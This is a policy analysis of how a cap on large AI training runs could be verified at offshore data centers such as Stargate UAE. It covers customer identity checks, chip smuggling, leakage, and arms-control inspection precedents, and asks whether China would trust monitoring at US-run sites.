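Some proposals would require companies that rent out AI chips to establish who their customers are, as banks must before opening an account. Koopmanschap and Barten found this duty, called "know your customer", in only two of the eight proposals they examined. Only Scher and colleagues would restrict cloud access for customers from countries outside the agreement.

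Some American rules already require such checks. According to BIS, a company that wants to export certain chips to China under a January 2026 rule must show that the recipient will screen remote users, and must list those from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. The November rule requires data centers to check who owns their customers, directly and indirectly.

At Stargate UAE, a useful check would record the customer's legal name, its owners up to the ultimate parent, who pays the bill, and how many chips it uses for how long. Inspectors could then tell which government should answer for the customer and whether its rental was large enough to break the cap. This would work well for a high cap. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours, which would cost $175 million at an assumed price of $2.50 an hour, and a cloud company would be unlikely to overlook a customer spending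 that much. It would work less well for a low cap, because a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would cost less than $2 million, an ordinary bill for a medium-sized business.

Inspectors can learn from an identity check whose logs to read, but not what the customer is computing. The check is also only as reliable as the ownership records behind it. A developer could rent through a reseller in one country that is owned by a holding company in another, and the cloud company might honestly report the reseller as its customer. The reseller would therefore have to disclose its own clients' names, and someone would have to check a sample of them.

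Splitting a run among several providers is easier to deal with, at least in principle. Each provider could send the inspectorate a coded identifier for every large customer, along with the compute that customer used. Inspectors would then add up the compute reported under each identifier. Providers would not have to show their customer lists to competitors, but they would all need to trace a customer to the same ultimate parent, or the codes wouldn't match.

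There is no outside customer to identify when a company trains in its own data center or when a host country's national lab does the training. Identity checks therefore address one of the four routes. They also help a little with smuggling, because a buyer with no plausible business is a warning sign there too.

### Smuggled chips

Estimates of chip smuggling are very uncertain. In 2025, researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. In a single cluster, 140,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in three weeks, and even 10,000 could do it in about ten months. Smuggled chips probably end up with many buyers, though.

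Prosecutors have proved smaller amounts. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty in a scheme to illegally export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. At roughly $30,000 each, that is more than 5,000 chips, enough to perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about two months. Court cases cover only the smugglers who were caught, so they give a minimum for the total amount smuggled.

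The most troubling recent case involves Megaspeed, a cloud company that Alice Huang founded in 2023. Nvidia approved it as a customer within four days of its creation, and it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. Two Chinese companies have since installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center linked to Huang, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). The link doesn't prove that those chips came from Megaspeed's stock, but it does mean that a verifier should not check a buyer less carefully just because it is large and well known to the supplier.

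The evidence against the Gulf states is weaker. In January 2025, an unnamed source told Reuters that organized smuggling of AI chips to China had been traced to Malaysia, Singapore and the UAE. American officials had earlier worried that G42 might pass technology to China, which the company denied. No court case or official finding appears to have publicly shown that advanced AI chips went from a Gulf data center to China. No Gulf state is on the new list of risky countries, but that is weak evidence in their favor, since Washington had diplomatic reasons not to add the UAE four months after raising its status.

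### A host that trains its own model

The UAE has already trained large models, such as Falcon 180B. No Gulf lab appears to have announced a training run near 10²⁶ FLOP, though one may soon have enough compute for such a run. If G42 had sole use of a fifth of the first phase, it could reach that total in about two months.

A host country can also build on an existing model. In September 2025, G42 and an Abu Dhabi university released K2 Think, a reasoning model built by further training an open model from Alibaba. Most of the compute had gone into training the original model in China. If an agreement counted only the new training, an Emirati lab could start from the best open Chinese model and stay far below a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP. The separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of older models would help prevent this.

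A protocol that only gave inspectors access to Stargate UAE would not close this route, because they would have no grounds to object to a large Emirati training run. The UAE could instead agree that nobody, including its own labs, may exceed the cap at the listed sites. Emirati researchers could still use any smaller clusters elsewhere in the country. This commitment would also be much easier to negotiate than a national limit on AI research.

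### Leakage in other fields

Economists have studied leakage most closely in climate policy. They measure it by dividing the increase in emissions outside a region with a carbon price by the cut inside it. In 2014, Branger and Quirion reviewed 25 modeling studies and found average leakage of 14 percent, or 6 percent if the region also charged for the carbon in its imports. In 2019, Naegele and Zaklan looked at actual trade and found no evidence that Europe's carbon market had pushed manufacturing abroad. However, Europe had given many factories free permits, so they had little reason to leave.

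Shipowners can escape a country's rules much more easily than steel companies can. An owner can move a ship to a laxer register with some paperwork and a fee, whereas a steel company that wants to escape a carbon price has to build a new steelworks elsewhere. More than 70 percent of the world's merchant tonnage sails under the flag of a country other than its owner's, and Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register over 40 percent.

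Moving AI training to a third country takes much longer if someone must first build a data center there. A developer that wanted to escape a cap today would need about two years to build a gigawatt campus. Once the campus is running and has chips to rent, the same developer would need only a contract and a network connection. A cap might therefore leak very little in its first year and a great deal in its third, even if the rules stay the same.

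Shipping also offers a partial remedy. Under the Paris Memorandum of 1982, European ports inspect foreign ships whatever flag they fly. MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, requires its members to treat nonmembers' ships no more favorably than their own. A ship registered in Liberia therefore still has to meet the standards enforced at Rotterdam when it docks there. In an AI agreement, suppliers could play the role of ports. Nvidia and the large American cloud companies could apply the cap to all their customers, including those in countries that had not joined.

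### Havens or choke points?

Many people would expect offshore data centers to become havens, because the host earns money from them and the developer escapes its own government's control. Southeast Asia's experience supports this view, especially how quickly customers looked for alternatives. A draft of the November rule reportedly listed Norway and South Africa among the risky countries, as 황 notes, so American officials seem to have expected demand to spread well beyond Asia.

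The opposite view is that a few large campuses are easier to close than many small ones. Stargate UAE's location is public, and it depends on American chips. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centers above about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is hiding them. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 fit into a shipping container. They acknowledge that the 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis, but the first phase of Stargate UAE is 25 times that size. If its compute were spread over 250 ordinary buildings, with about 1,000 H100-equivalents in each, inspectors could not be confident of finding them all.

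The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives governments 120 days to gather almost all AI chips into declared sites. The treaty's technical body could require fewer sites if there were too many to monitor. Small owners might have to move their chips into a larger data center and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

Which of the two views is right depends largely on the cap. A three-month run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs tens of thousands of H100-equivalents. Few data centers could host it, and nearly all of them are known. The suppliers could close these sites to a developer if they wanted to, although the US government would be acting against American companies in Abu Dhabi. If the cap is 10²⁴ FLOP, a three-month run at the cap needs only two racks, so closing the Gulf campuses would make little difference.

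If the parties singled out the UAE as a problem and restricted chips there first, customers would move to the next country with spare capacity, as they seem to have started doing in Asia. A rule that applies to developers and chips wherever they are would cover that country from the start.

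## Whether China would trust monitoring at US-run sites

Such a rule would work only if each power believed what it learned about the other's developers. Because OpenAI and Oracle will run the computers at Stargate UAE, the US government can learn a great deal about the site by demanding the operators' logs, questioning their staff in the United States, reading Nvidia's sales records and sending its export control officer to the site. China can't do any of these things and would have to rely on satellite images and spies.

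Having American companies run the sites is a good safeguard against cheating by the host. If G42 moved a thousand chips out of a hall, the American operator would probably notice and tell Washington. But China would worry less about G42 than about OpenAI training a forbidden model with the US government's approval, and nearly every record that could disprove such training would come from companies subject to American law.

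Suppose Chinese analysts see a 20 percent chance that the United States would break a training cap in Abu Dhabi. A cheating government would report full compliance, and so would an honest one, so the report should leave their estimate at 20 percent. If an independent check that catches 90 percent of violations found nothing, the estimate would fall to about 2 percent:

(0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 0.024

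### Meters that both sides can believe

Most checks on how chips are used need equipment inside the data hall, such as a meter on each rack's power cable. China might suspect that American-built meters gave false readings, and OpenAI might suspect that Chinese-built ones also recorded its secrets. In arms control, the inspectors *authenticate* a device by making sure that its readings are true, and the inspected side *certifies* it by making sure that it reveals nothing beyond what the parties agreed.

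From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA looked for a way to confirm that a closed container held weapons plutonium without revealing the warhead's design. They developed prototypes of an *information barrier*, a shielded box that takes the secret measurement inside and shows only a red or green light outside, but never used them in real inspections. A similar box on a server rack's power cable could compare the current with the declared computing work and report only whether the two matched.

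Both sides could build the monitoring device together. Britain and Norway began doing this for warhead inspections in 2007, using simple electronics that engineers from both countries could check. Simplicity matters because nobody can examine every transistor in a modern processor. Even as allies, the two countries needed years to develop a prototype.

*Random selection* requires less cooperation. One side builds more devices than the site needs, and the other picks some to take apart and some to install. Stargate UAE's first phase would need about 1,400 rack meters. If the factory made 1,500 and Chinese engineers dismantled 100 at random, their chance of finding at least one of k rigged meters would be roughly:

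P = 1 − (1 − 100/1,500)ᵏ

To hide a run of 10²⁶ FLOP spread over three months, the operator would need to rig the meters on about 180 racks, and the engineers would almost certainly find one. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would need only two racks, and the engineers would have about a 13 percent chance of finding at least one of the rigged meters. The method also fails if every meter has the same well-hidden flaw. The engineers would have to dismantle meters before installation, because OpenAI would be very unlikely to let China take away a meter that had recorded months of its work.

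Under the third approach, *neutral custody*, a third country would store the devices between the factory and the data hall so that neither side could alter them. Choosing that country would be hard. Swiss neutrality helped Crypto AG sell encryption machines to governments around the world, but the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned the company from 1970 and rigged its products. The UAE depends on American chips, so China would be unlikely to accept it as custodian. Joint custody would be better, with an American and a Chinese seal on every crate and both sides present whenever anyone opened one.

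China would be less willing to accept monitoring that relies on chips to report their own work. After the dispute over alleged tracking in Nvidia's H20 chips, Chinese inspectors would probably trust a meter on a cable more than a record produced by an Nvidia processor.

### Soviet inspectors at American bases

A rival's inspectors have visited American sites in third countries before. In the summer of 1988, Soviet teams inspected American missile bases in Western Europe, including Greenham Common in England, under the INF Treaty. Each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year at first, then 15, then 10, until inspections ended in 2001. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles under the treaty. The Soviets could send their own officers to check American declarations they doubted, and American officers did the same in the Soviet Union.

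The two sides still argued over equipment. At the Votkinsk missile factory, the Americans installed an X-ray scanner to tell permitted missiles from banned ones inside closed canisters. In the spring of 1990, Soviet officials objected to how the Americans wanted to operate it and shipped several missiles unscanned. The two governments soon settled the dispute, but they might have taken longer if the treaty had not also given Soviet inspectors a post at an American factory.

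The START treaty of 1991 added more types of inspection. Hosts could examine the inspectors' equipment to check that it did only what the treaty allowed. Under New START, its successor, inspectors chose one missile at a base and counted its warheads, which stayed under a cover that hid their design. The two countries completed 328 inspections before the pandemic stopped them in 2020. The inspections never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

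If the United States and China copied the INF Treaty's quota of 20 inspections a year, visits would be 18 days apart on average. The first phase of Stargate UAE could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 12 days, so a whole run could fit between two visits. Visits alone would therefore not be enough, and inspectors would come mainly to check the meters and seals.

### American spies among the inspectors in Iraq

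After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations sent inspectors to find and destroy Iraq's banned weapons. Governments lent the inspection agency, UNSCOM, most of its experts. In early 1999, The Washington Post reported that American intelligence had used UNSCOM to spy on the Iraqi military for three years without the agency's knowledge. Some of the technicians who maintained UNSCOM's monitoring cameras were American operatives, and the relay stations that carried the pictures contained hidden antennas for intercepting Iraqi communications.

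In December 1998, the United States and Britain bombed Iraq, and some of their targets belonged to the security services that UNSCOM's inspectors had been investigating. Iraq never let UNSCOM back in. A year later, the Security Council replaced it with an agency whose inspectors were UN employees. China, France and Russia abstained.

UNSCOM had also done its job, destroying large amounts of chemical weapons and equipment. Its history shows that a monitoring network, such as one in Abu Dhabi, makes good cover for espionage. Washington would likewise suspect Chinese technicians of spying if they maintained cameras and network taps near Al Dhafra Air Base. An AI inspectorate would also struggle to avoid borrowed staff, because most people who understand these clusters work for the companies it would inspect.

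### How China has treated inspectors

China has accepted international inspectors at home for more than three decades. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention when it took effect in 1997, declared former weapons production facilities, and has since received hundreds of inspections, many of them at ordinary chemical plants. International inspectors also monitor Japanese teams in China as they destroy chemical weapons that Japan's army abandoned there during the Second World War. China has therefore hosted a foreign-run operation under international inspection, as the UAE would.

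As a recognized nuclear power, China doesn't have to accept IAEA safeguards. It voluntarily offered some civilian facilities under an agreement that took effect in 1989. One was an enrichment plant with Russian centrifuges, where inspectors had to protect the Russian supplier's secrets. But China chooses which facilities to offer and can withdraw them. Its Additional Protocol, in force since 2002, mainly covers its nuclear dealings with other countries. These precedents suggest that China would accept routine visits to agreed sites, but they are weak evidence that it would allow searches elsewhere.

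China never joined the INF or START treaties, but it has some experience with reciprocal inspections. A 1997 agreement with Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan limits troops near their common borders and lets the parties check each other's forces.

Chinese negotiators have been most cautious about inspections that start with an accusation. In the talks on the 1996 nuclear test ban, China wanted to make such inspections hard to approve and objected to using foreign intelligence as grounds for them. Under the compromise, an inspection needs 30 of the 51 votes on the treaty's executive council.

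One reason for this caution is a 1993 incident in the Gulf, when the United States accused a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship spent weeks at sea before Chinese and Saudi officials inspected it in the Saudi port of Dammam, with American experts present. They found none of the chemicals, but the United States refused to apologize. The incident shows that a Gulf state can host an inspection involving both powers. It also gives Beijing a reason to demand consequences for false accusations.

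### The dialogue that began in 2026

The United States and China have started to talk about AI risks. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to hold a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the first round in September as part of trade talks, the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily reported in *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下，双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). The American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents and kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Excluding chip controls makes it awkward to negotiate a chip inventory in these talks.

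Both governments then published the results of Xi's visit to Washington. The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), establishes a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "in November 2026". It also establishes a communication channel for AI incidents. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House text has the same two elements but sets the next exchange "by November 2026" and calls the technology "super intelligence". The White House says both leaders agreed to use that term, but it does not appear in the Chinese text.

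Neither text provides for inspections or exchanges of data about chips. The White House did not say what counts as an incident, and Berkowitz (2026) adds in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Stan quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, as saying that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

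It is unclear whether the November session took place. On November 10, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the two sides had talked at a technical level but had nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). The same day, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as upcoming and noted that nobody had said who would staff the incident channel.

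Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on November 19 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The leaders made that agreement themselves, and as of December 5 there appears to be no public confirmation that the dialogue held a separate session in November. The technical talks may have been what the White House meant by an exchange "by November". No public account of any of these meetings mentions verification. The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where the two leaders expect to meet again.

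### What Chinese officials and scholars have said

No Chinese official appears to have said publicly whether China would want to inspect American-run data centers in the Gulf, or would let Americans inspect its own. Official statements have been general. After the September summit, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the leaders would use the dialogue to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). In Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to address AI security risks together and keep the technology under human control, while Trump opposed global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

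*共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), a commentary on the state-run news site China Economic Net, proposes that China and the United States improve risk assessment, share experience and analyze dangers jointly. It also criticizes countries that put up technological barriers against each other. Joint analysis would require some exchange of information, but the commentary does not propose inspections.

Chinese scientists have been more specific. In September 2024, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and other Chinese researchers signed a statement in Venice with Western colleagues. It called for funding research on verification methods that protect secrets, and suggested that states might one day use them to check each other's declarations of large training runs. The researchers signed as individuals, but their support means that China has respected experts who could help design monitoring equipment.

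American comments on AI safety talks could make China more suspicious. According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former US officials argued in July that the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. An official in Beijing could expect American inspectors to learn even more.

### Three ways to monitor the site

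The United States could itself report on the site, an international body could inspect it, or China could send its own inspectors in exchange for American visits to Chinese-run sites.

| Design | What China would get | What the United States would risk | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| American reports | Figures that it can't check inside the building | Very little | Annual declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention |
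| International inspectorate | Findings from people whom neither government employs | Leaks through the staff | IAEA and chemical weapons inspections |
| Reciprocal inspections | Observations by its own experts | Chinese engineers close to American chips and models | INF and START |

*American reports* could start at once. China could compare them with satellite images and any customs data that the UAE shared. This might expose a large error in the reported number of chips, but not a forbidden training run. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspectors, shows the danger of relying on declarations. Its members began exchanging annual reports in 1987, and the Soviet Union took part while secretly running a huge biological weapons program. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the program in 1992.

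An *international inspectorate* would best fit China's past practice, since China already admits inspectors from the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. China would still need evidence that the staff were independent. Under both bodies' rules, a state can reject individual inspectors in advance, so the United States could keep Chinese nationals out of Abu Dhabi, and China could keep Americans out of its own sites. If both did so, each would depend on inspectors from third countries, where few people know the equipment well.

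*Reciprocal inspections* would give China the best evidence, but a fair exchange is hard to find. Alibaba's data centers in Dubai are probably far too small to match Stargate UAE, so China would likely have to open a large site on its own territory in return for access to one in the UAE. Beijing could reasonably call that unequal, since the US would not be opening a site on its own soil. The two sides could instead trade equal numbers of visits, as the US and the Soviet Union did under the INF Treaty, and add a site in the US later.

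Mixed teams under an international body look like the best compromise. Inspectors from the US, China and a third country would visit each site together, and the instruments would send the same readings to Washington and Beijing at the same time. China would not have to rely on a US summary of the readings, and Chinese inspectors would never be alone with American server racks.

### Is Abu Dhabi easier to enter than Texas?

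When Congress put the Chemical Weapons Convention into domestic law in 1998, it allowed the president to refuse an inspection in the United States on national security grounds and barred inspectors from sending samples to foreign laboratories. Lawmakers might well want similar exceptions for data centers in the United States. Those exceptions would not automatically apply in the UAE, where the host government decides who enters.

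The UAE also has good relations with China, and Chinese citizens can visit without a visa. If the inspection took place there, neither president would have to let the other country's officials into a data center at home. If the trial went badly, the two countries could end it without closing anything on their own soil. However, China could not infer from a clean result in Abu Dhabi that the same company was complying in Texas, where it could train the same model. China might also suspect that the United States was offering a site prepared for show.

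The first obstacle is American security rules. Under US export law, letting a foreign national see controlled technology can count as exporting it, so letting a Chinese inspector look inside an open rack might require a license. Such a visit would also conflict with the aim of most American chip rules for the Gulf, which is to keep China out. AsiaOne reported that Bessent called the American lead in AI the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. Spying allegations involving Nvidia's former chief executive and a Chinese national have made any Chinese access harder to defend in Washington.

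The UAE would probably not admit Chinese inspectors against American wishes. In 2021, it stopped construction at a Chinese-run terminal in Abu Dhabi's Khalifa Port after American officials warned that China was building a military facility there. The Emirati government said it disagreed with the assessment but had taken American concerns into account. It now has much more to lose, because Washington could cut off the UAE's supply of AI chips.

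But the UAE's dependence on Washington does not necessarily keep Chinese inspectors out. Britain and West Germany were closer to the United States in 1988 than the UAE is today, and they admitted Soviet officers to American bases because Washington asked them to. If an American president wanted Chinese inspectors at Stargate UAE, Emirati alignment with the United States would make it easier to arrange their access.
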